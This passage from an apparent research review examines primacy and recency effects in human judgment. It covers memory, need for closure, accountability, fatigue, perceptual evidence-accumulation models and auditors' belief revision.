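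Participants also knew that the medicine's effect had changed, since on both schedules they gave clearly different ratings for the beginning and the recent period. Rottman and Zhang calculated how strong an effect people would have inferred from their memories of individual days. With perfect memory, the calculated strength would have differed by 0.67 between the two halves. With participants' actual memories, it differed by 0.17 for the single sitting and by 0.04 for the daily schedule, and the 0.04 was not reliably different from zero. After 24 days, then, people could hardly have worked out the change from the days they could recall. They may still have remembered events that they could not connect to a picture, which the test would have missed.

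Simple online updating does not explain this either. A judge who keeps only a current estimate and adjusts it after each event has no record of earlier estimates. Rottman and Zhang's participants knew both the earlier and later strengths, so they must have kept more than a single running belief.

### Why recall does not reveal what drove a judgment

In an online task, asking judges what they remember could mislead a researcher about which evidence influenced them, because an item can change the impression and then be forgotten. Someone in Dreben and colleagues' step-by-step groups would probably recall the first item well, though the last one had the most influence on their final rating.

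Even a strong match between recall and judgment does not show that the remembered items caused the judgment. Lodge and colleagues, in *An Impression Driven Model of Candidate Evaluation*, point out that people tend to recall evidence that agrees with their current attitude. A voter who dislikes a candidate for other reasons may recall the candidate's scandals because of that dislike.

Beauvois and Cambon (1997) explain why asking people what influenced them can also produce inaccurate answers. Suppose a manager reads that an applicant left a job after three months and decides that he is unreliable. She then reads that he once missed a deadline and takes this as further proof. Later she remembers that he is unreliable but has forgotten the short job. To explain her decision accurately, she would have to retrace her judgments without the information that started them. Beauvois and Cambon argue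 that people find it easier to rely on a theory of how such information usually affects them. The manager might say that missed deadlines matter a lot to her, although she might have excused this one if she had read about it first.

A memory test can also interfere with the judgment, as it seems to have done in Anderson and Hubert's experiment. Aldrovandi and colleagues always asked for the judgment first, because recalling the items beforehand can strengthen the connection between recall and judgment. Researchers can find out more directly what influenced a judgment by changing the evidence or its order and seeing how the judgment changes, as they do when they use mirrored sequences or estimate position weights.

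### Objections to a two-way division

The finding that memory and judgment are unrelated in online tasks depends partly on how researchers measure memory. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, argues that asking people to recall the original facts poorly captures what was on their minds when they judged. In a direct comparison, memory was related to judgment when the measure used material that people generated themselves, but not when it used standard recall.

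Aldrovandi and colleagues make a similar criticism of Hastie and Park's measure, which treats every recalled argument as equally important. Two people who each recall four favourable arguments and two unfavourable ones both score 0.67, but if an unfavourable argument came to mind first for one of them, that person may have judged more harshly. Aldrovandi and colleagues also note that people tend to stop searching their memory once they feel sure enough, so a test that asks for everything they can remember includes items they never used in their judgment.

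Their own experiments went further, finding a link between recall and judgment when people knew they would have to judge. In one, 38 people rated the pleasantness of lists of six words. Some lists contained one unpleasant word, which lowered the rating more when it came first or last than in the middle. The rating was also lower if people could recall that word afterwards. A second experiment replicated the link between recall and ratings with a surprise memory test, so preparing for a test did not cause the link.

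Their third experiment tested whether memory causes the effect. After half the lists, people spent ten seconds on an alphabet task before giving their rating. The delay made an unpleasant last word harder to recall and reduced its effect on the rating. The delay made no difference when the unpleasant word came first or in the middle. If people had relied only on an impression formed while reading, a delay after the last word should not have mattered.

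However, an impression could include a brief reaction to the latest item that fades within seconds, which would make the recency in the ratings disappear even if recall played no role. Rating the pleasantness of unrelated words is also an unusual task. Aldrovandi and colleagues acknowledge that judging a person may work differently, since people have a lot of practice at it. They found the same connection between recall and ratings in short illustrated stories, although only the last position had extra influence there.

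*The effect of the amount of information and its relevance* (1986) examined judgments that people made from memory and found signs that they used the stored information as a single unit. If so, even a memory-based judgment need not match the items a person can recall one by one.

Aldrovandi and colleagues suggest that people may do both, forming an impression as the information arrives and then adjusting it for whatever comes to mind most easily, but they say their results cannot distinguish this from judgment based on memory alone. One result from their first experiment seems to favour the combined account. When people failed to recall a list's unpleasant word, they still rated the list about 8.5 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than lists without one, apparently because the word had affected their impression before they forgot it. The surprise-test experiment showed no such difference,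 however. People also did not have to list every word they remembered, so they may have remembered some of the words they left out.

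## Experiments on accountability, need for closure and fatigue

Anderson and Hubert's recall task may have reduced primacy by making people pay more attention to the later words. If so, primacy should grow when people want to stop weighing evidence and shrink when they have a reason to continue. In papers published in 1983, Arie Kruglanski and Tali Freund tested this idea by varying how much people wanted a quick answer, and Philip Tetlock tested it by varying whether people would have to justify their answer to someone.

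Kruglanski, whose work led to the concept of the need for closure, defines it in *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness* (2004) as the desire for a firm answer to a question, whatever that answer is, rather than confusion or ambiguity. *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996) divides it into urgency, the wish to reach an answer soon, and permanence, the wish to keep it. For example, a landlord might read two references for a tenant, the first full of praise and the second mentioning late rent. A landlord who wants the matter settled seizes on the praise and skims the second letter, while one who fears choosing badly reads both carefully, so the order matters less.

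In the belief-adjustment model, this would be a fall in sensitivity to new evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn used such a fall to explain primacy in long series but did not specify its rate. The rate might differ between people and situations because their need for closure differs, which could also explain why primacy can appear after only a few items.

### Time pressure and the fear of being wrong

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three experiments with a total of 200 high school students and 144 women training as teachers. One experiment tested primacy in impressions of a person. Some participants were under time pressure, which made a quick answer more attractive, and others expected to have to justify their judgment, which made a mistake more serious. Primacy was stronger under time pressure and weaker among those who expected to justify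 their answers.

Another experiment applied the same two manipulations to numerical estimates. People tend to overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, for example, the chance of all seven is only 48%. One explanation is that people start from the 90% and adjust too little. Time pressure increased such errors, and accountability reduced them.

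Boredom can have a similar effect. In experiments that Donna Webster published in 1993, people judged a speaker's true opinion from her speech criticizing student exchanges. Some expected to watch a comedy video afterwards, which made the judging task seem dull, while others expected a statistics lecture, which made it seem attractive. Those who found the task dull were more likely to assume that the speaker meant what she said, even when she had little choice about what to say. But when Webster first led people to suspect that a writer's situation had shaped a text, boredom could make them more likely to attribute the text to the situation. The need for closure therefore seems to strengthen whichever explanation comes to mind first.

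Kruglanski also reports that people under time pressure, in a noisy room or doing a dull task were more confident in their judgments, even though they considered fewer alternatives. A judge who stops weighing the evidence early may therefore feel more confident than one who considers all of it.

Kruglanski also predicts that when people want a particular answer, welcome information will influence them strongly whether it comes first or last, and unwelcome information mainly when it comes first. For example, a parent who first hears good news about a child's schoolwork may pay less attention to the criticism that follows, while a parent who hears the criticism first will listen carefully for something better. Kruglanski knew of no direct evidence for this prediction.

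### Having to justify a judgment

In Tetlock's 1983 experiment, some participants read the evidence against a criminal defendant first, and others read the evidence in his favour first. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), summarizing the experiment in *Accountability*, write that people who expected to justify their views remembered the evidence better and showed no primacy. Another summary from the same year, in Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger's *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, makes the weaker claim that primacy was reduced.

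Participants who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify their judgment still showed primacy, so the warning had to come first. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, found the same limit when people read someone's answers to 16 items of a personality test and predicted the person's other answers. The warning improved predictions only if it came before people read the answers.

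The likely reason is that people form an impression while they read. If they know in advance that someone may challenge them, they look for weak points in their first impression and notice evidence against it. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism. A warning given after they have read the evidence can make them think harder about what they remember, but it cannot change how they read it.

### Where accountability fails

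Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested when accountability makes people think harder. They asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants expected to justify their views to someone who was liberal, conservative or of unknown opinions. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating their position, and half afterwards. Trained coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, giving higher scores to people who recognized several sides of an issue and connected them.

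| Audience | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability clearly increased complexity only when people did not know the audience's views and had not yet taken a position. Their gain over people with no audience was about 0.9 standard deviations, estimated from the reported test statistic. People who knew the audience's views moved towards them. On a 7-point scale where higher scores were more liberal, the average position was 5.48 among people facing a liberal audience, 4.80 among those with no audience and 4.36 among those facing a conservative one.

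People who had already taken a position used their thoughts to defend it. In step-by-step responding, each answer is a small commitment, so an accountable judge might defend an early score against later evidence. This would produce primacy where the belief-adjustment model predicts recency. The experiment did not test this possibility, because no new evidence arrived after people had taken a position.

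Outside the laboratory, people usually know what their audience wants. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several agencies. Accountability sometimes led the staff to emphasize information their audience would find acceptable over the most accurate information. Similarly, Holderness et al. (2022), in *Mitigating the Effects of Auditors' First Impressions of Client Personnel*, found that supervisors' preferences influenced the risk judgments of 124 practising auditors.

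Accountability can also make people give weight to irrelevant information. Tetlock and Boettger had 160 students make predictions about a person, such as the grades of someone who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read irrelevant facts, such as how often he played tennis. These facts made predictions less extreme, especially among accountable students. Accountable students also responded more to additional relevant facts, so they used more of the information but were no better at telling which of it was useful. The experiment had only 10 students in each condition, but the result suggests that accountability can make judgments worse when a record is long and much of it is irrelevant.

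There is less reason to expect accountability to correct recency than primacy. Tetlock and Kruglanski both started with primacy, which judges can overcome by taking late evidence more seriously. In the belief-adjustment model, greater attention to late evidence can replace primacy with recency. In the earlier example of 20 positive items followed by 20 negative ones, a judge whose sensitivity fell by 10% per item ended at 0.70, which is primacy. If accountability cut that rate to 5%, the judge would end at 0.24, a slightly larger error toward recency. Accountability might still help judges whose recency comes from carelessness about earlier evidence, and researchers have tested this with auditors.

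### Mental fatigue

Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, compared students who had just taken a long final exam with students who were not tired. The tired students showed more primacy in their impressions of a person. This difference disappeared when students expected to account for their impressions.

The two main explanations are that tired people may find thinking more unpleasant and so want to finish sooner, which is a need for closure, or that they may be unable to take in as much information. The accountability result favours the first explanation, since tired students could apparently process the later information when they had a reason to. It does not rule out the second, because people with reduced capacity can sometimes compensate with extra effort. The exam may also have left students stressed, relieved or distracted as well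 as tired.

The two explanations are also hard to separate in studies of time pressure. Kossowska, Bukowski and Czarnek (2014) discuss earlier work in which deadlines made people worse at using information that arrived late in a reasoning task. An instruction that only praised quick answers made people rely more on what they already believed, and the timing of the information mattered less. A deadline could therefore produce primacy even in people who don't want to settle the question early.

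Their own experiment, with 111 students, gives some evidence against a simple loss of capacity. Students named the ink colour of colour words, which takes longer when the word names a different colour. The delay was 123 milliseconds for students encouraged to work quickly and 166 milliseconds for those encouraged to work carefully. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers combined two manipulations that were inconclusive separately.

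### How reliable the effects are

The primacy results have been replicated several times, but mostly by one laboratory, and Kruglanski coauthored every study he lists as a replication. Freund, Kruglanski and a colleague ran three more experiments for *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (1985). They varied the wish for a quick answer through time pressure or by asking for either one overall judgment or several separate ones. They varied the fear of a mistake by describing how it could harm the person being judged or by telling participants that others would evaluate them. All three experiments supported the predictions, as did later studies with different methods, including one that measured the need for closure with the questionnaire in Webster and Kruglanski (1994), *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*.

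This variety of methods makes it unlikely that a quirk of one manipulation explains the results, but it does less to rule out chance findings or selective publication. Sullivan's much larger experiments found only a small primacy effect, and a change in a small effect is hard to detect. If primacy shifted ratings by 0.2 standard deviations in rested people and 0.4 in tired people, an experiment would need nearly 800 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The early experiments were far smaller, so either primacy was much stronger under their conditions or some of their results were due to chance.

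Accountability can remove primacy only where primacy occurs, and it also does not occur reliably in legal cases like the one Tetlock used. Qiao and Lagnado's participants showed recency or no order effect. Engel, Glöckner and Timme, in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, tested primacy and recency as rival predictions in two studies of a mock legal case, with 221 and 332 participants. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, an article on courtroom persuasion, reports that published research did not find that primacy drives verdicts.

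The fatigue result needs the most caution because it rests on one study, of a kind that has since replicated poorly. The best-known theory of mental depletion, from Roy Baumeister and colleagues, holds that self-control draws on a limited resource that effort uses up. Wright et al. discuss the "crises" over this theory. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues reported an effect close to zero when 23 laboratories repeated the same depletion experiment. That experiment used a short computer task rather than a long exam and measured self-control rather than primacy, so it does not refute Webster and colleagues' result. It does show that a single experiment on fatigue is weak evidence.

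There is reasonable evidence that people show less primacy when they know before seeing the evidence that they will have to justify their judgment to someone whose views they do not know. Tetlock's group and Kruglanski's group found this separately. The evidence that wanting to finish quickly increases primacy is consistent, but most of it comes from one group, and it is unclear how much of the effect is due to motivation. The direction of the fatigue effect is plausible, but one study is not enough to estimate its size.

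### From one exam to hours of rating

The students in Webster and colleagues' experiment were already tired when they began, and they formed an impression of one person. Someone who rates long records for hours becomes tired while reading the evidence. If attention fades within a record, the rater pays less attention to the late steps and primacy grows. If the rater partly recovers between records but starts each one a little more tired, the first steps may matter more in later records than in earlier ones. An experiment with a single judgment after an exam cannot distinguish these patterns.

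Repeated rating changes more than tiredness. Raters may become bored, or hurry because they are paid for each record, and both should increase the need for closure. But they also learn the task, so each judgment takes less effort, which should reduce that need. Researchers could measure the combined effect by giving raters mirrored sequences at the start and end of a shift. The difference between the two orders would grow if fatigue increased primacy.

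The benefit of accountability may also fade over time. In Tetlock's experiments, accountability helped when people did not know their audience's views, which was easy to arrange for a single session. A rater whose supervisor reviews every batch soon learns which labels the supervisor prefers, and can then save effort by giving those labels. Tetlock's participants similarly moved towards their audience's views when they knew them.

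## Perception experiments that measure the weight of each moment

Most of the experiments described so far collected too few judgments from each participant to estimate that person's position weights. In perception experiments, a display lasts from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, so one viewer can judge hundreds of them. The evidence in each display also varies randomly from moment to moment, so researchers can estimate how much each moment affected the choice.

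The most common display is a cloud of moving dots. Most move at random, while a percentage, called the coherence, move together to the left or the right, and the viewer reports the direction. Bronfman, Brezis and Usher (2016), in *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, used two disks whose brightness changed every 100 milliseconds, and asked viewers which had been brighter overall.

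Researchers can regress choices on the random fluctuations at each moment, as Schlottmann did with her cards. They can also add a brief pulse of extra evidence at different times and compare its effects. Bronfman and colleagues used a third method, keeping the total signal the same but moving more of it into or out of one fifth of the display. This would not change accuracy if a viewer weighted every fifth equally, so if accuracy rises when more of the signal falls in the first fifth, that fifth has more than its share of the weight. In simulations, this method needed a tenth as many trials as a regression on random fluctuations. All three methods give a weighting curve, which plots the position weights over the length of the display.

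### Leaky and unstable accumulation

In the usual models of these choices, the viewer adds up noisy evidence until the time comes to answer. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, analyse one that Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed in 1993:

dx = (λx + A) dt + c dW

Here x is the running total of evidence, positive if it favours one option and negative if it favours the other. A is the average evidence per unit of time, and c dW is random noise. When the display ends, the viewer chooses according to the sign of x.

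The constant λ determines how evidence already in the total changes over time. If λ is 0, the total is a plain sum. If λ is negative, old evidence decays, and if λ is positive, old evidence grows, so an early lead tends to widen by itself. Evidence that arrives t seconds before the end shrinks or grows at the rate λ for t seconds, so its weight in the final total is proportional to exp(λt).

Suppose a two-second display favours the left by one unit per second in its first half and the right by the same amount in its second half. Ignoring noise, the totals are as follows.

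| λ (per second) | First second adds | Last second adds | Final total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.23 | −0.63 | −0.40 | Right, the later evidence |
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | Either |
| +1 | +4.67 | −1.72 | +2.95 | Left, the earlier evidence |

This is the weighted-prior model in continuous time. The prior weight of 0.88 from Benjamin and colleagues corresponds to a λ of about −0.13 per item, and a prior weight above 1 to a positive λ. As with the hazard-rate rule, some leak is sensible if the source of the evidence can change during the display, but in these tasks the source normally cannot change.

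Marius Usher and James McClelland suggested a source for λ in *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001). In their leaky, competing accumulator, each option has its own total, which leaks at a rate k and inhibits the other total with a strength w. In the simplified version that Bogacz and colleagues analyse, subtracting one total from the other gives the equation above with λ = w − k. The model produces primacy when inhibition is stronger than leak and recency when it is weaker, and the two cancel out when they are equal. Usher and McClelland also introduced experiments that control when the evidence for each option arrives, and reported that the results supported their model.

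### Decision bounds

Accuracy usually stops improving after a certain viewing time, and researchers long took this as a sign of leak. Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, tested another explanation, that viewers may settle on an answer once the running total of evidence reaches a certain level, or bound, and ignore the rest of the display.

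In one experiment, two trained monkeys judged the direction of moving dots in displays lasting from 80 to 1,500 milliseconds. Up to about 420 milliseconds, their sensitivity improved roughly with the square root of viewing time, as expected if they added up all the evidence. Beyond that it improved much less. Leak and a bound can both explain the slowdown, but they predict opposite weighting curves, because leak removes early evidence and a bound shuts out late evidence.

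Kiani and colleagues first examined 1,811 trials that had no net motion and lasted more than 700 milliseconds. The animals' choices were related to random fluctuations early in the display, and much less to later ones. They then gave one monkey 18,017 trials, each with a 200-millisecond pulse of slightly stronger or weaker motion. In displays of 700 milliseconds or more, early pulses influenced the choice, but pulses that began in the later half of the possible starting times had no detectable effect.

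A bound can produce this primacy without any loss of evidence. Suppose a viewer reaches the bound by the end of the first third of a display in 30% of trials, by the end of the second third in another 30%, and never in the remaining 40%. The viewer gives full weight to each third they use. The average weights across trials are still roughly 1, 0.7 and 0.4, a gradual decline that occurs in no single trial.

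A leaky model does much worse. The version that best fitted the animals' accuracy had a time constant of about 0.3 seconds, so evidence from one second before the end would have kept only 3.5% of its weight. This is strong recency, but the animals showed primacy. They also had to keep looking at the display until it ended, so making a judge watch all the evidence does not ensure that the judge uses it.

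### What happens when displays last longer

The pulse results count against leak, but they do not prove there is a bound. *Using Time-Varying Evidence to Test Models of Decision Dynamics* (Tsetsos, Gao and colleagues, 2012) showed with simulations that the leaky, competing accumulator also produces primacy when inhibition is stronger than leak. It also reported two experiments in which people watched moving dots. People showed robust primacy when they had to respond within 300 milliseconds of the end of the display, and weighted early and late evidence more equally when they had one second. Kruglanski and Freund's participants also showed more primacy under time pressure, although the deadline in the dot experiments limited only the time for responding, not the time for viewing.

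Varying the length of the display can distinguish a bound from the competing accumulator. Viewers have more time to reach a bound in a longer display, so a bound should make primacy stronger there. Tsetsos and colleagues found that for two of their ten participants, the primacy in short displays weakened or turned into recency in longer ones. The competing accumulator can reproduce this shift, but a bound alone cannot.

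Bronfman and colleagues found a similar change in whole groups. Each brightness sample lasted 100 milliseconds, so a three-second display contained 30 of them.

| Length of display | Samples | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | Primacy |
| 2 seconds | 20 | Primacy |
| 3 seconds | 30 | The first and last fifths counted more than the second |
| 5 seconds | 50 | Recency |

The three-second result appeared in a group of 13 people and again in a group of 20 others, though each comparison only just reached statistical significance. Of the 20, 13 showed the pattern individually. Bronfman and colleagues put the chance rate at a quarter, but a third seems more accurate, since any of the three segments they compared, each a fifth of the trial, could have had the lowest weight. The observed 13 of 20 is well above either figure, so the three-second curve probably doesn't come only from averaging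 people who show primacy with people who show recency.

Bronfman and colleagues explain the change from primacy to recency with a competing accumulator in which leak grows and inhibition weakens as the display goes on. Early evidence pushes the totals towards one option while competition is strong. Later, competition weakens and new evidence can reverse the lead. A reversal near the end is the most likely to last. They fitted the model only to the three-second choices. With the same parameters, it correctly predicted primacy for the shorter displays and recency for the five-second one. These predictions support the model more strongly than the quality of its fit does, because it has two more parameters than the ordinary competing accumulator, which can improve the fit on their own.

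They also considered three other explanations. If viewers showed primacy on some trials and recency on others, both ends should have stood out in short displays too, but they did not. If attention lapsed and then returned, the weights in five-second displays should have risen and fallen, but they only rose. If the visual system gradually adapted to the flicker, late evidence should have lost weight in the longer displays.

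Among the 33 people who saw three-second displays, those with more uneven weights were less accurate (a correlation of −0.5). Viewers also made poor use of the extra time. Accuracy in the first experiment rose from 72.9% after one second to 79.6% after three, but it would have reached roughly 85% if sensitivity had kept improving with the square root of time.

These results, like Pinsker's with investors, conflict with Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction of a force toward primacy in long series. The recency appeared at 50 samples, well past the model's cutoff for a long series. But a flicker in brightness is a much smaller item of evidence than a company announcement, so the number of items may not be comparable.

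### When early evidence changes how later evidence looks

Even when displays are of similar length, some experiments find primacy and others find even weighting or recency. Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021), in *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, suggest that the result depends on why the task is difficult. In some tasks, each moment is hard to see but nearly all point the same way, as with faint but steady dot motion. In others, each moment is clear but the moments disagree, as when people hear clicks in both ears and judge which side had more.

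In the first kind of task, a viewer who already leans towards an answer has strong expectations about the next moment. These expectations help the viewer see what is there but can also lead them to count the same evidence twice.

Suppose a viewer is 80% sure that a display tilts left overall, and the next image is too blurred to contain any information. If nine images in ten match the overall tilt, the viewer should expect a 74% chance that this one tilts left. A viewer who mistook that expectation for something seen in the image would become 90% sure that the display tilts left. If only six images in ten match, the expectation is 56%, and the same mistake raises confidence only to 81%. Beliefs therefore reinforce themselves much more when most images match the overall tilt. An ideal observer would subtract the expectation before counting the image as evidence. Lange and colleagues argue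 that the brain does this only partly, because it has to approximate the calculation.

Lange and colleagues showed 12 people ten images in a row, each for 83 milliseconds, and asked them to judge whether the images tilted mostly left or mostly right. In one condition the images were noisy but mostly agreed, and in the other they were clear but often disagreed. The researchers matched the difficulty of the two conditions.

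The weights were flat or falling with the noisy images and flat or rising with the clear ones. All 12 people shifted in the predicted direction, nine of them significantly. Because the same people viewed both kinds of image, stable differences between people cannot explain the shift.

To find out whether a bound produced the primacy, Lange and colleagues fitted a model that included both a bound and a version of λ. With the noisy images, λ was positive for every participant, so beliefs strengthened themselves. Removing this self-reinforcement from the fitted model eliminated about 99% of its primacy, and removing the bound eliminated about 18%. These add up to more than 100% because the effects overlap: stronger beliefs reach a bound sooner.

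A positive λ could come from expectations changing what people see or from inhibition between two accumulators, so the fit alone cannot separate these explanations. The change in λ's sign when only the type of difficulty changed is stronger evidence for the role of expectations, because a fixed balance of inhibition and leak would not predict it. Bronfman and colleagues' results with disks are harder to reconcile with the theory. Viewers could notice each change in brightness and the samples often disagreed, as in the clear-image condition, yet one- and two-second displays produced primacy. The differences in brightness may have been harder to see than the tilted images, but no one has compared how visible they were in the two tasks.

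### Telling the mechanisms apart

A falling curve can come from a bound, from inhibition between accumulators, or from expectations that bias how later evidence is interpreted. A rising curve can come from leak or, as Bronfman and colleagues describe, from a ceiling on the total. Once the total reaches the ceiling, further evidence for the leading option is lost, while evidence against it still counts in full. Because each shape has more than one possible cause, there is reason to distrust any explanation based on the shape of a single curve.

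| Mechanism | Average weighting curve | Effect of a longer display |
|---|---|---|
| Constant leak | Rises | More recency |
| Ceiling on the total | Rises | More recency |
| Decision bound | Falls | More primacy |
| Self-reinforcing total | Falls | More primacy |
| Growing leak and weakening inhibition | Falls in short displays | Both ends stand out, then recency |

Changing the length of the display separates the last row from the others, but it does not separate a bound from a self-reinforcing total. Researchers can separate those two by examining single trials. With a bound, all evidence counts equally until the viewer reaches the bound, and later evidence counts for nothing. With a self-reinforcing total, late evidence counts a little on every trial. Researchers can also ask viewers when they made up their minds. In *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, five people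 watched moving dots for a period that the experimenter chose, then set a clock to the moment when they felt they had decided. If that moment marks a bound, evidence that appears after it should have little influence.

Viewers may also choose how much weight to give each moment. In *Strategic and Dynamic Temporal Weighting for Perceptual Decisions in Humans and Macaques*, people and monkeys gave more weight to whichever part of the display regularly had the strongest motion. When the motion was equally strong throughout, their weights varied more from session to session. Giving more weight to early evidence is therefore not proof of a bound. Kiani and colleagues' monkeys had some reason to rely on early evidence, since the displays in the main experiment lasted only 330 milliseconds on average and the animals could not tell when one would end.

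Short decisions are a poor test of whether evidence leaks away over time. In the urgency-gating model, a rival to perfect accumulation, the leak is rapid. *The computations that support simple decision-making* discusses an experiment in which researchers found that early evidence influenced decisions and concluded that there was no leak. The conclusion was premature, because a person who decides quickly will still have some of the early evidence even if the leak is fast. With a time constant of 0.3 seconds, evidence that is 0.3 seconds old still has 37% of its original weight.

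Models other than accumulators can produce the same curves. *People display consistent recency and primacy effects in behavior and neural activity*, which covers judgments of both perception and value, describes population-coding models. In these models, groups of neurons respond to each stimulus, and the viewer reads an average from their combined activity. If the response to earlier stimuli fades, the average leans towards the later ones, and the curve matches that of a leaky accumulator even though the viewer keeps no running total of evidence for two options.

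### From seconds to minutes of reading

The leak rates in these models cannot carry over to reading. With the leak that fitted Kiani and colleagues' accuracy data, anything from two seconds ago would have about a thousandth of the weight of the present moment, and no one could judge a paragraph. A reader who gave the first minute of a ten-minute document half the weight of the last would have a leak more than two thousand times slower. Tsetsos, Pfeffer and colleagues (2015) note in *Action Planning and the Timescale of Evidence Accumulation* that even within perception the timescale varies widely between people and situations.

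The tasks differ in other ways too. Samples of brightness are all of the same kind and require no interpretation, while a sentence can change the meaning of an earlier one. A reader, unlike the viewers, can pause or go back. The viewers also practised on hundreds or thousands of displays, whereas many judges see a particular kind of document only a few times.

The mechanisms are more likely to generalize to reading than the rates are. A reader who is convinced halfway through a report may skim the rest, much as a viewer who has reached a decision bound gives less weight to later evidence. A reader who expects the rest of a report to resemble the beginning may read an ambiguous passage as more of the same. Lange and colleagues' theory predicts that this effect will be strongest when individual passages are unclear but the document seems consistent. No perception experiment has tested either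 prediction on text. The switch from primacy to recency in longer displays is harder to extend to reading, because it depends on how leak and inhibition change over a few seconds.

*Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* tested how answering partway through affects the weight people give to evidence. Participants received evidence in two intervals and gave an estimate at the end. On some trials, they also made a choice after the first interval. When they did, they gave more weight to the first interval and less to the second than when they made no choice. The effect appeared in a perceptual task with 10 people and a numerical task with 20.

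Step-by-step responding usually produces recency, but here an early answer had the opposite effect. This may be because a choice commits a person to one side, as a stated position did in Tetlock's work on accountability, whereas people can adjust a probability rating slightly after every item. The experiment did not compare choices with probability ratings, and it had only two intervals, so it cannot show what would happen if people made a choice after every item.

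## Experiments with auditors, doctors and other professionals

If training or high stakes removed order effects, auditors and doctors should be free of them. They have years of practice, and their mistakes can ruin a client or harm a patient. People in perception experiments also practise, on thousands of displays, but little depends on any one answer.

Most of this research concerns auditors, whose work resembles the process the belief-adjustment model describes, because they revise an opinion as evidence about a company arrives piece by piece. Many of the experiments use a going-concern judgment, in which the auditor assesses whether a troubled company will still be in business in twelve months.

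Kahle and colleagues reviewed the experiments in auditing, tax and financial accounting and concluded that recency in short series depends on people's effort rather than their experience. Pietsch and Messier (2017) summarize that review and later work in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*. They write that the research generally confirms recency, and that experience usually fails to reduce it and sometimes increases it. The studies disagree more about what reduces recency than about whether it occurs.

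### Audit evidence in two orders

*Sequential Belief Revision in Auditing* (Ashton and Ashton, 1988) reports five experiments with simplified audit problems. Auditors' beliefs depended on both the order of the evidence and how it was presented. Auditors also responded more strongly to evidence against their current belief than to evidence for it, although earlier research suggested that people in general do the opposite. In terms of the contrast rule, the auditors had a high sensitivity to negative evidence, which makes recency larger.

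Richard Tubbs, William Messier and Robert Knechel repeated the test with more realistic cases and 251 experienced auditors. In *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, order made no significant difference when all the evidence was favourable or all of it unfavourable. With two conflicting items, auditors who answered after each item showed recency, while those who answered once showed no order effect. With four items, both groups showed recency. This fits the idea that people can combine two items in their heads but update step by step when there are four. As in several studies of other groups, though, auditors who answered once after two items did not show primacy.

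Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, provide the clearest figures. They tested 253 experienced auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, using a case based on a real audit. The auditors first estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the company would survive, and then received more evidence, half of it favourable. In the first experiment, 161 auditors read four items and gave a new estimate after each. In the second, 92 auditors read eight longer items and gave one new estimate at the end. The table shows the average change from the first estimate, in percentage points.

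| Experiment | Favourable evidence last | Unfavourable evidence last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four items, answer after each | +8.4 | −4.0 | 12.4 |
| Eight items, one answer | +0.8 | −10.9 | 11.7 |

The gap was nearly the same when participants gave a single answer, as the model predicts for complex items. The experiments also differed in the number and length of the items, so they do not isolate the effect of the response method.

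Koch and colleagues also gave the auditors a questionnaire on professional skepticism. One part measured how they examine evidence, including whether they question what they read and wait before judging. In the first experiment, the gap was 16.5 points among auditors who scored low on this part and 7.6 among those who scored high. This difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.087), so it is suggestive at best.

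Those two groups also allow a rough check of the contrast rule. Among the low scorers, the favourable items raised the estimate by 21.6 points when they came first, about 46% of the distance to 100. The unfavourable items lowered it by about 19 points when they came first, or 35% of the distance to 0. Under the rule, the gap between the orders is 100 times the product of these two fractions, or 16 points, and the actual gap was 16.5. The same calculation gives 16 points for the high scorers, whose gap was less than half that. The calculation assumes that both groups started from the average estimate for their order. If that is roughly right, the rule describes the less skeptical auditors well but leaves out something the others were doing.

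The order of evidence can affect auditors' decisions as well as their estimates. Ricchiute reported in *The Accounting Review* that the going-concern decisions of audit partners, the most senior people in a firm, were affected by the order of the working papers that document an audit. In *Are Spanish auditors skeptical in going concern evaluations?*, 81 auditors and 104 postgraduate students judged a company's prospects. Those who read the unfavourable evidence last were less confident that the company would survive and chose more severe audit reports.

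As with investors, some of this recency may be reasonable if auditors assume that items appear in the order they happened. *"Order Effects" Revisited* distinguishes a trend effect, which is a response to the dates of the evidence, from recency, which is a response to its position in the file. Auditors who received mixed evidence without dates showed recency. They had no firm reason to favour the last item, but they could have guessed that it was the newest.

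### Whether experience helps

Studies conflict on whether experience reduces recency. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found less recency among more experienced auditors. Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996), in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, asked auditors how well a company's internal controls would prevent errors, and found that recency was no smaller among the experienced ones. Experience also made no difference in the Spanish study, and it did not prevent order effects among Morton's auditors.

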